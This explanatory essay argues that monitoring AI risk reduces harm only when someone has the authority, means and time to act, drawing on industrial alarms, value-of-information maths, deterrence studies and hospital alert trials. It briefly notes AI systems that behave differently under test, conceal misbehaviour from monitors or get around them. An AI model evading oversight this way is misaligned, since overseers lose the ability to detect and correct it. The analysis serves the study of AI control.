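# Why monitoring AI risk without the capacity to intervene can fail to reduce harm

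## What monitoring does, and what must follow before it reduces harm

Monitoring means collecting information about a system or activity to notice danger or harm. Companies monitor the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they run, researchers keep databases of AI failures, and governments ask developers to report very large training runs and publish lists of possible emergencies. All of this produces signals, which are outputs that suggest harm is happening or likely. A signal may be wrong, and a correct one changes little until somebody acts on it. Suppose an alarm rings in a factory because a machine is overheating. The workers know what the alarm means, but none of them has permission to switch the machine off, and it catches fire before a manager arrives.

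In industrial safety, the definition of an alarm includes the response to it. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, classes an alarm that requires no operator action as a nuisance that does not meet the definition of an alarm. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, applies a similar test at chemical plants and oil and gas sites. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a company relies on to reduce the risk of a major accident should include a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, the operator's response, and the equipment, such as a valve, that carries out that response.

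Disaster agencies treat storm and flood warnings the same way. The glossary entry *early warning system* from UNDRR, the UN's disaster agency, lists four parts: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. If one part fails, the whole system can fail. WMO, the UN's weather agency, counts a warning system as effective only when people act on its warnings.

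AI monitoring is newer, and plans for it often leave out the response. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

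### From signal to outcome

The outcome is the harm itself, such as deaths, intrusions or financial losses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. We split the last step into three, making a chain of six links, because an intervention can fail by never happening, by coming late or by missing the cause.

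1. Somebody or something has to detect the event. Detection fails when the evidence is hidden, delayed or scattered across separate systems. Automated monitors also miss things: Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, and not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.
2. Somebody has to interpret the signal, telling real danger from a false alarm and judging how serious it is. This includes triage, which means sorting signals by urgency so that limited staff deal with the most serious first. Volume is the usual cause of failure. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there in 1994, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. Over a longer period, people who receive many false or minor alerts tend to stop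 acting on them, a tendency known as alert fatigue.
3. Somebody has to decide. Decisions stall when no threshold says how bad is bad enough, or when two people each assume the other will choose. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of the second kind when they documented the duties of two overseers of an AI hiring system.
4. The person who decides has to be able to act. The factory workers fail at this link.
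5. The action has to come in time. If an AI system's action becomes irreversible when it goes live, a human check placed after that moment "can only document the result", in the words of *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).
6. The action has to work. Restarting a faulty system clears the symptom and leaves the fault. Remediation, meaning removal of the cause, may require new software, new training data or withdrawal of the product.

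Suppose each of the six links in the chain holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held. All six then hold about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), so the system prevents about half of the accidents it could have prevented. A perfect detector would raise that only to about 59% (0.9⁵). If nobody can act, the fourth link never holds, and the system prevents no accidents however good the detector is. For comparison, HSE's lower class of safety alarm can be credited with cutting risk by a factor of ten at most, and even that requires the sensor, operator and equipment together to fail no more than one time in ten.

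The calculation covers only the planned route. Its result of zero is wrong if the signal also reaches a journalist, a customer or a rival firm that acts on it without any plan.

### The parts of a response channel

A response channel is a named actor with the authority, means and time to act on a signal, and a rule or habit for doing so. Detection is paired if someone has set up such a channel in advance, and unpaired otherwise.

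Authority is the right to halt a system, refuse a release or withdraw a product without first asking someone who may be unavailable. Means are what people need to exercise that right, such as a working off switch, access to the system, money and the skill to use them. It is easy to have one without the other. A regulator may have a legal power but no engineers, and an engineer may know exactly which process to stop but lack clearance to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight leaves people responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it, which creates an illusion of human control.

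Whether people have time to intervene depends on how fast the danger grows compared with how fast they respond. Under HSE's principles, alarms should be set at levels that leave operators enough time to finish their response before conditions escalate. Workload also reduces the time people have to respond. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load for each human reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause its low-priority AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or bring in more reviewers.

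A decision rule sets the response to a type of signal, for example "if the agent tries to delete customer records, suspend it and call the duty engineer". HSE likewise expects every alarm to have a defined response. The owner is the person or office responsible for carrying out the rule. Naming one prevents cases where everyone has seen the alert but nobody has acted on it.

Overseers must also be willing to intervene, which an organisation chart will not show. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines an effective overseer as someone with causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A supervisor who has the power and knowledge to stop a system may still hold back because stopping it costs the company money. Organisations can test for this with drills. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes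 adding known failures to the cases awaiting approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload.

### Four settings for AI monitoring

Runtime monitors are programs that check an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs. They come in three designs. A log-only monitor writes a record that engineers or auditors may read hours or months later, when they can repair the system and perhaps reverse the damage. An alerting monitor notifies a person, usually on the staff of the company running the system, who can step in if they have the tools and time. A blocking monitor stops the action itself, so the response is partly automated and happens at software speed. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* covers the second and third designs, in which monitoring flags an anomaly and then either halts the agent or escalates to a human.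 The case for halting is stronger when the stakes are higher and the action is harder to undo. A log entry may be enough if an agent schedules a meeting badly, but a deleted database or a bank transfer calls for more.

When monitoring blocks an agent's actions automatically, every false alarm stops legitimate work. Alerting a reviewer instead creates what *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes as a race. If the agent keeps working while the reviewer considers the alert, the reviewer may reject a step after later steps have built on it. If everything stops, a single doubtful case holds up unrelated and harmless work. Developers often combine designs. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen traffic, slower and more thorough classifiers that examine what the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of the logs. The later layers can find failures that the fast ones miss, but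 only after a delay. Layering also saves computing power. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the more intensive analysis only on flagged traffic. Human review has not seen similar savings, and they point out that someone still has to review the flags. Many users do not watch their agents at all while they work. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored their agents in real time and mostly checked the finished output, possibly because they had handed over small, simple tasks.

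Incident databases collect reports of cases where an AI system contributed to harm, and sometimes of near misses. Editors of public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on news coverage and submissions from the public. Researchers, journalists, policymakers and companies can read the entries. The system's developer, the organisation using it and in some cases a regulator could change the system, but the editors have no power over any of them. Sidhu and colleagues say that collecting incident information does not in itself enable learning or reduce risk, though they credit public databases with putting outside pressure on AI companies.

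Compute reporting is a duty to tell an authority about AI training or chip use above a set amount of computing power. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, developers of the largest general-purpose models must notify the European Commission. These reports come early but provide little evidence of danger, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. The developer can always pause or change its plans, but whether officials can make it do so depends on what further powers the law gives them and whether they have staff who can judge the reports.

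Risk registers are official lists of possible emergencies, with estimates of their likelihood and impact. Ministers, civil servants, emergency planners and the public can all read Britain's National Risk Register, for example, but the departments that hold the budgets for stockpiles, staff and exercises are responsible for the response. Years may pass between a register's warning and the harm, so speed is seldom the obstacle. A response is more likely to fail because no one has decided to act or taken responsibility for acting, since a department can accept an entry as accurate and still spend its money on something more pressing.

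### Oversight and control

Laws and company policies often promise "human oversight" of AI without saying whether the human can stop anything. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. Control aims to prevent failures before or during a system's use, through measures such as programmed limits and shutdown procedures. Oversight happens after the event, or at the level of policy and management, and detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid them in future. The paper concludes that oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control. In its example, software flags an anomaly and alerts a person, but the harm stops only if that person has a control to use.

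Manheim and Homewood see some value in oversight after the fact. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment soon enough can reverse it. Where the damage is permanent, a record of the failure can't help the first victim, but it can push managers to take more care, help the firm avoid repeating the mistake, and warn other firms. These benefits depend on honest disclosure by companies that have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to look hard for them. Manheim and Homewood consider such methods insufficient to prevent loss of control over AI systems.

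Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, include the ability to intervene in their definition of human oversight, so they would not count a person who can only watch a system as overseeing it. The difference matters when a company says that its system is "under human oversight", because the phrase could mean that somebody can stop the system, or only that somebody may review what it did later.

### Comparisons with drug safety and cybersecurity

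Few AI monitoring schemes are old enough to show how they affected the amount of harm, but two older fields have better records. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after approval to find side effects that trials missed. Regulators have issued warnings for decades, and researchers can compare prescriptions, hospital admissions and deaths before and after each one. In cybersecurity, organisations share threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the software flaws they exploit. Researchers can then scan internet-connected systems to see who installed the fix and how long it took. In both fields, researchers can check what recipients did with the information, which AI incident reports seldom allow.

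The comparisons with medicine and cybersecurity have limits. A drug's chemistry stays the same, whereas developers replace AI models every few months, and Rao and colleagues note that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results. Medicines regulators can restrict a drug or take it off the market, but few authorities have equivalent powers over AI, and a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) cannot recall the copies. Software flaws can often be patched, while fixing a model's bad behaviour may require retraining, with an uncertain result. Some AI systems also behave differently when they detect a test, which a drug cannot do. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that cybersecurity had decades to build shared tools and standards, and AI agents are spreading faster than that. The two fields are probably the best guide to how people respond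 to warnings, such as when a busy doctor or system administrator decides whether to act on one, but they are a weaker guide to how well AI failures can be found or fixed.

### What counts as evidence

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Counts of reports, alerts and warnings read do not measure that. Incident reports may rise because there is more harm, because there are more users, or because the reporting form is simpler, so they can increase even while harm falls. Detection rates measure only the first link of the chain, and response times only the fifth. Evidence that monitoring reduces harm has to show fewer deaths, intrusions or losses than would have occurred without it. This requires a comparison with a similar group that received no signal, or with a reliable record of what was happening before the signals began.

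## Theory: what a warning is worth when nobody can act on it

In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the worth of a warning signal can be measured as its value of information. This is the loss a person should expect if they choose with what they know now, minus the loss they should expect if they choose after the signal arrives. If they would make the same choice whatever the signal was, the two losses are equal and the value is zero.

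Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, credit Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with first setting out the idea in detail. Raiffa and Schlaifer popularised it in the 1960s, and Ronald Howard published a paper called *Information Value Theory* in 1966. Jackson and colleagues use the method to decide which health data are worth collecting. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the formula is:

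V = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − Eₛ[ minₐ E[L(a, θ) | s] ]

Here a is an action, θ is the true state of affairs (such as whether an AI system is about to do damage), L(a, θ) is the loss from that action in that state, and s is the signal. E means an average weighted by probability. In the first term, the decision maker picks the action with the lowest average loss. In the second, the decision maker sees the signal before picking the best action for it, and the outer average covers all possible signals.

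Now suppose that only one action is available. The second term is then the average loss from that action after each signal, averaged over all the signals. This equals the average loss with no signal, so V = 0 even if the detector is perfect.

A lone decision maker can always ignore a signal, so V is never below zero either. In Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 6*, the economist David Pannell applies this to farmers who monitor their soil. At worst, he writes, the monitoring is worth zero before subtracting its cost, so a farmer who pays for it and cannot use it loses money. To value any such measurement, Pannell suggests asking what the farmer would do without it, what the farmer might do differently with it, and what difference that would make to the payoff.

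Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 105* describes a case in which satellite data led to a lake being closed earlier, and 400 fewer people had symptoms of illness as a result. The data would not have prevented any of these illnesses if it had not changed the closing date.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sets an AI agent to work on its customer database every night. Each night is one run. A run is harmful with probability 2%, and a harmful run costs 100 (in thousands of dollars, say). Stopping a run costs 5 in lost work, whether or not it was dangerous. A runtime monitor raises an alert on 90% of harmful runs and on 5% of safe ones. Over 10,000 runs, the company can expect these numbers:

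| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe runs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Without a monitor, the company can let every run go ahead, with an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 per run, or stop every run, with a loss of 5 per run. It lets them go ahead because the expected loss is smaller.

If the company has the monitor and an engineer who can stop a run at once, it stops the 670 runs that set off an alert. This creates an average loss of 0.067 × 5 = 0.335 per run. The 20 harmful runs that the monitor misses add another 0.002 × 100 = 0.2. The total expected loss is 0.535, so the monitor is worth 2 − 0.535 = 1.465 per run. Almost three quarters of the alerts are false, but the engineer is right to act on every one, because a 27% chance of losing 100 is worse than a certain loss of 5.

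If the engineer cannot stop a run, the same 670 alerts arrive, but the 180 harmful runs among them still do their damage. Those runs contribute 0.018 × 100 = 1.8 to the expected loss per run, and the missed ones add 0.2. The total is 2, the same as without a monitor. A flawless detector would help only a company that can stop runs, cutting its expected loss from 0.535 to 0.1 (0.02 × 5).

A monitor can be worthless even when the company can stop a run. Stopping is worthwhile only when the chance of harm, given the alert, is above 5% (the cost of 5 divided by the harm of 100). Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as gathering evidence until they have enough to justify intervening, which in this example means a 5% chance of harm. If the monitor flagged 40% of safe runs, only about 4.4% of its alerts would be real (180 out of 4,100), and a sensible engineer would ignore them all. The company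 would then need a better monitor rather than more diligent staff, although an outsider might blame alert fatigue.

Information is worth most when the decision is finely balanced. *The value of information* (Macauley, 2006) illustrates this with a textbook example of a farmer who can harvest everything today, or spread the work over two days at lower cost and risk heavy rain. For a $50,000 crop, a perfect forecast is worth the most, almost $3,900, when the farmer would otherwise be indifferent between the two options. In the AI example, the balance point is a harm rate of 5%, where the monitor would be worth about 4 per run. If fewer than about 0.3% of runs were harmful, the monitor would be worth nothing, because almost every alert would be false. Monitors for rare events therefore have to be very accurate, unless the harm is so large that stopping on a weak suspicion is still worthwhile.

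Delay reduces the monitor's value without removing it. If the engineer can stop a run only after half the damage is done, the runs that the monitor catches add 0.018 × 50 = 0.9 to the expected loss per run. Stopping still adds 0.335 and missed runs still add 0.2. The total is 1.435, so the monitor keeps less than 40% of its value.

A shortage of staff has a similar effect. Suppose the company can stop runs in time, but its staff can review only 200 of the 670 alerts. If they review alerts in random order and stop every run they reach, they catch about 54 of the 180 harmful runs. This averts about 5,370 in harm but loses 200 × 5 = 1,000 from stopping runs. The net gain over 10,000 runs is about 4,370, or 30% of the 14,650 that a full staff would save, and the loss per run is about 1.56. If the staff could put all 180 real alerts among the first 200, the loss per run would fall to 0.3. That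 is lower than with a full staff, because they would stop far fewer safe runs. But to sort alerts that well, they would need a second signal much better than the monitor's.

All these figures hold only if the engineer is willing to act. A post on the blog Living on the Real World points out that "action can be taken" differs a little from "action will be taken".

### When other people can respond

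*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) traces the theorem to David Blackwell, who proved that adding noise to an observation cannot help a rational decision maker in a game against nature, where one decision maker faces chance. The paper also explains why the result can fail when there are several players. The others may change their behaviour because one player has become better informed, which can leave that player worse off.

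Other people's reactions can also make unpaired detection useful. The engineer with no off switch still has a loss of 2 if everyone else carries on as before, but other people may change what they do. People at risk may protect themselves, and publicity may put pressure on whoever is responsible. The watched party may behave better, designers may learn from the records, and the evidence may build support for powers that do not yet exist. Each of these five routes works only under certain conditions.

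People at risk can protect themselves only if a warning reaches them in time, they understand it, and they have a way to respond that they can afford. Suppose the monitor's alerts go to the company's customers, who can lock their accounts. If this costs 5 per alert in total and averts half the harm, the loss is 1.435, the same as when the engineer stops runs late. If the customers have no way to lock their accounts, the loss is 2. Macauley argues that better storm forecasts would do little for many people in developing countries because they have few ways to respond. In the United States, people may keep building on floodplains even when the maps improve, because federal flood insurance reduces what a flood would cost them.

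Publicity works only if its audience has some influence over the responsible party. According to *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), a disclosure rule works when consumers see the information, understand it and change what they buy, and companies then notice the change and respond by reducing the risk. The rule fails if consumers have no real choice, or if companies misread what consumers want. It can also reward the wrong improvement, since hospitals that have to publish some measures of safety may let unpublished risks grow or discourage high-risk patients from seeking care there.

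The best evidence for this route comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from that of the inspection. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have, and injuries fell. Violations fell by 73% at other companies within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). All of the improvement was in areas with strong unions, probably because workers in other areas had no way to turn bad publicity into demands. Some AI companies have also improved their products after bad publicity, for example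 from public audits of face recognition, but AI users seldom have anything like a union.

Learning requires records detailed enough to reveal a cause, and a designer who reads them and can change the next version. If the logs of the first 5,000 runs led to a repair that halved the chance of harm, the total loss over 10,000 runs would fall from 20,000 to 15,000, even if nobody ever stopped a run. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar role for logging and incident reporting, which produce data on how often AI incidents happen and what they look like for use in other parts of risk management. Learning across companies is harder because, according to *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), no existing body appears to have both the access and the mandate to receive reports of every type of incident from all developers.

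Publicizing errors can also make it harder to learn from them. When reformers in the United States proposed public reporting of medical errors, a coalition of groups representing doctors and hospitals defeated the plan. *Targeted transparency in the information age* recounts doctors' argument that public reports could drive physicians to hide their mistakes to avoid liability. The argument served doctors' interests, but it may still be right. The designer of a monitoring scheme may have to choose between the franker reports that a confidential system may collect and the greater pressure that a public one puts on the people it names.

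### Deterrence

Monitoring can reduce harm before any alert sounds if the people being watched behave better because of it. Suppose the team that builds the company's agent takes more care once it knows that the directors will see the alerts, and the probability of harm halves to 1%. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 100 = 1, even though nobody can stop a run. That is lower than the expected loss when the company stops runs late (1.435) or with too few staff (1.56), but higher than when it stops them promptly (0.535). A company with both deterrence and prompt stopping would lose only 0.39.

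Monitoring deters only if the watched party can change its behaviour and expects a poor record to have bad consequences. The party must also be unable to switch the monitoring off or tell when it stops. Field studies in India and the United States test these conditions.

In 2010 the health authority of the Indian state of Karnataka designed a system to reduce absence at its rural health centres, where doctors were present only 36% of the time. Staff pressed a thumb to a reader at the start and end of each day, and the device sent the record to a central office. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2014), in *Deal with the Devil*, randomly assigned the system to about 140 of 322 centres. The state could deduct absences from the staff's leave and had planned to, but never did. Supervisors approved most of the doctors' requests for exemption. Attendance rose by 14.7% anyway, and the share of babies born under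 2,500 grams fell by 26%.

The whole increase came from nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists, whose attendance rose by 18%. Doctors came no more often than before. Dhaliwal and Hanna argue that this was because nurses were better off in government jobs than private ones, whereas doctors had good private alternatives and officials were afraid of losing them. Monitoring also made staff less satisfied with their jobs, made it harder for the centres to hire nurses, and raised what mothers paid for deliveries. The effect on attendance held for about ten months and then weakened as the pilot wound down.

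The Karnataka trial therefore supports deterrence without actual penalties, at least for a while and for people who had reason to fear them. An earlier trial suggests what happens when that fear goes. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2016), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse*, studied government nurses in Udaipur, also in India. A non-governmental organisation recorded the nurses' attendance and the government punished the worst absentees. At first the scheme was extremely effective. Within months the local health administration was letting nurses claim more and more exempt days, and after 18 months the scheme had no effect at all. Even the early success did little for patients. According to J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, no more people visited the centres when the nurses were there.

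A third Indian trial, by contrast, paired detection with a consequence. In *Monitoring Works*, Duflo and Hanna report on schools that checked teachers' attendance every day with cameras and based teachers' pay on the results. Absence fell by 21 percentage points and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Duflo and Hanna conclude that teachers respond strongly to financial incentives, so cameras alone would probably have achieved less.

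Some air pollution monitors under the United States' Clean Air Act take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule that polluters know. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found from satellite data that the air was significantly worse on the days in between. Polluters cut back for the day of the reading, especially in cities at high risk of breaking the legal limit. The inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that soot rose by about 4% when daily monitors were offline and by 9% at sites that sample every third day, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026).

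Some of those shutdowns may have been deliberate. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local governments' monitors were more likely to stop on days when those governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less often on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI company that controls when its own monitors run has the same opportunity.

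Monitoring AI poses a difficulty that monitoring nurses or factories does not, because the monitor may be watching the model as well as the company. *Fixed or just hidden?* argues that penalties for misbehaviour can select for models that conceal it. Deterrence would then reduce the number of alerts without reducing the harm.

### False assurance

People may also take more risk because they believe somebody is watching. Suppose the company's managers hear about the new monitor, assume it will catch any problem, and give the agent access to more sensitive records. The probability of harm rises from 2% to 3%. If nobody can stop a run, the expected loss rises from 2 to 3, and the company would have been better off without the monitor.

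If an engineer can stop runs promptly, the same carelessness does much less damage, and the loss is 0.68, still far below the loss of 2 with no monitor. The probability of harm would have to rise above 12%, six times its original level, before the company lost more than it did with no monitor. With unpaired detection, any increase in risk-taking makes things worse unless one of the five routes makes up for it. This is the main theoretical reason to worry about a monitor that seems harmless because it only collects information.

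The classic evidence comes from a 1972 US Food and Drug Administration rule that required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs. *The Lulling Effect* explains how such a rule can backfire if parents leave the caps off because they are hard to open, or let children get at the bottles more often. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* reports that poisoning rates for the products with caps did not fall, and that poisonings from related products without caps rose. It attributes this partly to parents becoming less careful, but says other changes in behaviour may have contributed. A cap still protects a child whenever a parent closes it. Monitoring without the capacity to intervene offers no such protection to offset carelessness, so the comparison probably understates the danger.

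In government, the people who take the extra risk may be officials deciding whether to buy an algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight give policymakers and the public a "false sense of security", so that agencies adopt flawed systems in high-stakes settings. The same rules shift blame for harm from agency leaders, who decide how the systems work, to frontline staff, who have little power, and leaders who expect this have less reason to be careful.

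False assurance can also build up slowly from good luck. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) examines three cases from older technologies in which organisations gradually came to accept mounting warning signs. It finds the same process in AI, where each generation of systems released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. A monitor can reinforce this process. In the worked example, 98% of runs end well whether or not anyone answers the alerts, so managers who ignore the alerts will usually appear to have been right.

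Bottle caps and government algorithms are quite different from a runtime monitor on an AI agent, and the size of the effect there is uncertain. It is still worth taking seriously because, in the calculation, a rise in the chance of harm from 2% to 3% would be enough to turn a useless monitor into a harmful one, and a company would find it hard to notice that rise in a few hundred runs.

### Monitoring first, powers later

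Supporters of monitoring may accept all of this and still want to start with monitoring. Legislators and company boards rarely grant a power to halt valuable systems without evidence of harm, and only monitoring can supply that evidence. Monitoring is usually cheaper and less contentious than a power to intervene, so it can start sooner. It also helps people design that power to address failures that really happen. Other fields have developed this way. Drug regulators' powers, for example, grew over decades as evidence of harm accumulated. Weil and colleagues note that governments increasingly turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies are impractical, so rejecting a weak measure may leave no measure in place.

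Suppose, in the example, that 2,000 runs of unpaired monitoring persuade the directors to give an engineer an off switch, which then works for the remaining 8,000. The total loss is 2,000 × 2 + 8,000 × 0.535 = 8,280. It would have been 5,350 with the switch from the beginning, and 20,000 without any monitoring if the directors would never have acted unprompted. Each thousand runs of delay adds 1,465 to the loss, which may be worth accepting, but only if the switch arrives.

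Critics reply that disclosure may not lead to action. A review of the book *Full Disclosure* in The American Prospect grants that the expectation of bad publicity alone sometimes makes companies and agencies fix a problem, but warns that disclosure can also be "a substitute for effective action". A government that has set up a database can say it has dealt with the issue. Companies that pay for disclosure also have more at stake than the scattered public that benefits, so they have more reason to lobby over any further measures. Weil and colleagues found that some transparency policies improve over time while others turn into costly and irrelevant paperwork. The ones that improve tend to have organised supporters, or companies that gain a competitive advantage from disclosing.

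The Karnataka trial is hard to reconcile with the monitor-first argument because officials already had the data and the power to act. The state government had started the scheme itself, but it did not deduct absences from leave balances because enforcing the rules would have upset staff whom it could not easily replace. When it held video conferences to urge local health officials to be stricter, absence did not change. More evidence would not have solved the problem, since everyone already knew that the doctors were away.

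The argument for monitoring first is therefore strong when the people in charge haven't acted because they don't know about the danger, but weak when they know about it and have reasons to live with it. It also depends on how much harm could occur before anyone gains the power to intervene. If an agent sometimes books the wrong hotel, monitoring it for years without that power may do little harm. But if the harm is large and permanent, the first confirmed alert may come too late for the power to help. A company or legislature can answer part of this objection by agreeing at the outset which finding will trigger the new power and who will hold it. For example, the directors could promise an off switch as soon as the monitor records three confirmed cases of harm. Without such a commitment, supporters of monitoring first are relying on future decision makers to be more willing to act than present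 ones.

### The Signal-Time-Authority proposal

An independent researcher has proposed a test, called Signal-Time-Authority, to distinguish watching an AI system's actions from being able to stop them. The test applies to a particular action, such as sending an email, deleting data or moving a robot's arm, and to the moment after which nobody can prevent its consequences. Oversight counts as relevant to control only if, before that moment, there is a usable signal, enough time to respond, an actor with real authority to block or redirect the action, and a policy that sets the response in advance. If any of these is missing, the monitoring may still help with audits and later improvements, but it does not control that action.

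Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control already covers much of this. The proposal's more useful additions are practical. An organisation that claims oversight should name the danger, the action at issue and the person with authority over it. It should also say when it will withdraw the claim, for instance if the system gets around the monitor or the audit logs fail.

The proposal also takes seriously the harm that intervening can do. A drone that shuts down in mid-air falls, and a medical device that stops may interrupt treatment. In the worked example, if stopping a run caused a loss of 30 instead of 5, acting on every alert would bring the loss to 0.067 × 30 + 0.2 = 2.21, and the company would do better to ignore its monitor. The monitor would have no value even though the company had a signal and the time and authority to act on it.

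The supporting evidence is thin. The researcher's simulations run on invented data under rules the researcher wrote, and the proposal presents them only as a check that the idea is consistent. In them, monitoring that could only diagnose problems failed to prevent unsafe actions, which follows almost directly from the assumptions. Abrupt shutdown prevented some unsafe actions but caused more harm of its own. Neither result shows how often real AI systems lack one of the four conditions, or how much harm would disappear if companies supplied it.

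The four conditions are also yes-or-no, though what they test usually comes in degrees. An engineer who stops runs halfway through the damage has too little time to prevent all of it, but still prevents more than half a unit of damage per run. A checklist that fails both this engineer and one with no off switch would hide a real difference. The test also leaves out willingness to act. Karnataka's officials would have passed it, because they had a daily signal, months to respond, legal authority and a written attendance policy.

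## Randomised trials in which only the alert was varied

In theory, an alert is worth nothing to people who would do the same thing without it. Researchers can test whether an alert makes a difference by sending it to some people, chosen at random, and withholding it from a control group. If the groups are large, they will be alike in almost everything except the alert, so the alert probably caused any clear difference in what happens next. Researchers have run such trials in hospitals, where computers alerted doctors to patients with failing kidneys, and on the internet, where researchers wrote to the owners of computers with known security flaws.

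Neither setting is a perfect test of detection without the capacity to intervene, because the doctors and many of the owners had the authority to act. But the doctors had no treatment that was sure to work, whereas most of the owners could install a patch.

### Alerts for kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and their death rate in hospital is nearly ten times that of other patients. It causes no symptoms, and *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that fewer than half of cases appear in the patient's record. A computer can detect it from routine blood tests by looking for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Many American hospitals and Britain's National Health Service therefore introduced automatic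 alerts, expecting doctors who noticed the condition to treat it better.

According to the review *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, the first randomised trial of such an alert took place at the University of Pennsylvania. A team led by F. Perry Wilson, a kidney researcher now at Yale, published it in *The Lancet* in 2015. They assigned 1,201 patients to the alert and 1,192 to usual care. The alert paged the patient's doctor and pharmacist and included a link to treatment guidelines, according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*.

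After seven days the two groups did not differ on a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis (cleaning the blood by machine) and death. Within 14 days, 7.7% of the alert group and 7.1% of the control group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors who received alerts did not order more creatinine tests, call in more kidney specialists or prescribe fewer drugs that can damage the kidneys. Medical Xpress' *Electronic alerts may do more harm than good for kidney patients* (2015) reports that they did arrange more specialist visits and dialysis in one subset of patients, but without an accompanying improvement in care. Wilson's explanation in that article was that the team had given clinicians a tool and "didn't teach them how to use it".

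The 2021 trial was larger, with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, and used a more insistent alert. When someone with authority to enter orders opened the chart of a patient with kidney injury, the software either showed a pop-up or logged the alert without showing it, depending on the patient's group. The pop-up linked to a menu of low-risk tests. Staff had attended talks about the condition and the alert, but the talks recommended no treatment.

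Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury, compared with 20.9% of the control group. The data are reasonably compatible with anything from a 7% reduction in risk to a 13% increase (the 95% confidence interval), which almost rules out the 20% reduction the team had hoped for.

Doctors did notice the pop-up. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the control group, and urine tests for 17.0% and 14.9% respectively. By the end of the stay, the condition was on the problem list of 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the control group. If that list is a fair guide to what doctors knew, the alert made them aware of the condition in only about seven more patients per hundred. Roughly a fifth of all patients had a bad outcome, so even a perfect treatment for those seven would have prevented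 only one or two bad outcomes. A benefit that small would be hard to detect in a trial of 6,000 people.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 patients in the trial, 15.6% of the alert group (59 people) died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the control group (33 people). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

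Wilson and colleagues found no cause for the deaths. The extra fluids did not explain them, and neither did the type of staff who saw the alert or the number of other alerts they received, which counts against alert fatigue as the cause. The researchers suggest that the pop-ups may have distracted doctors from more important care, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of a lawsuit. Larger hospitals may also have more systems for catching errors such as a wrong dose.

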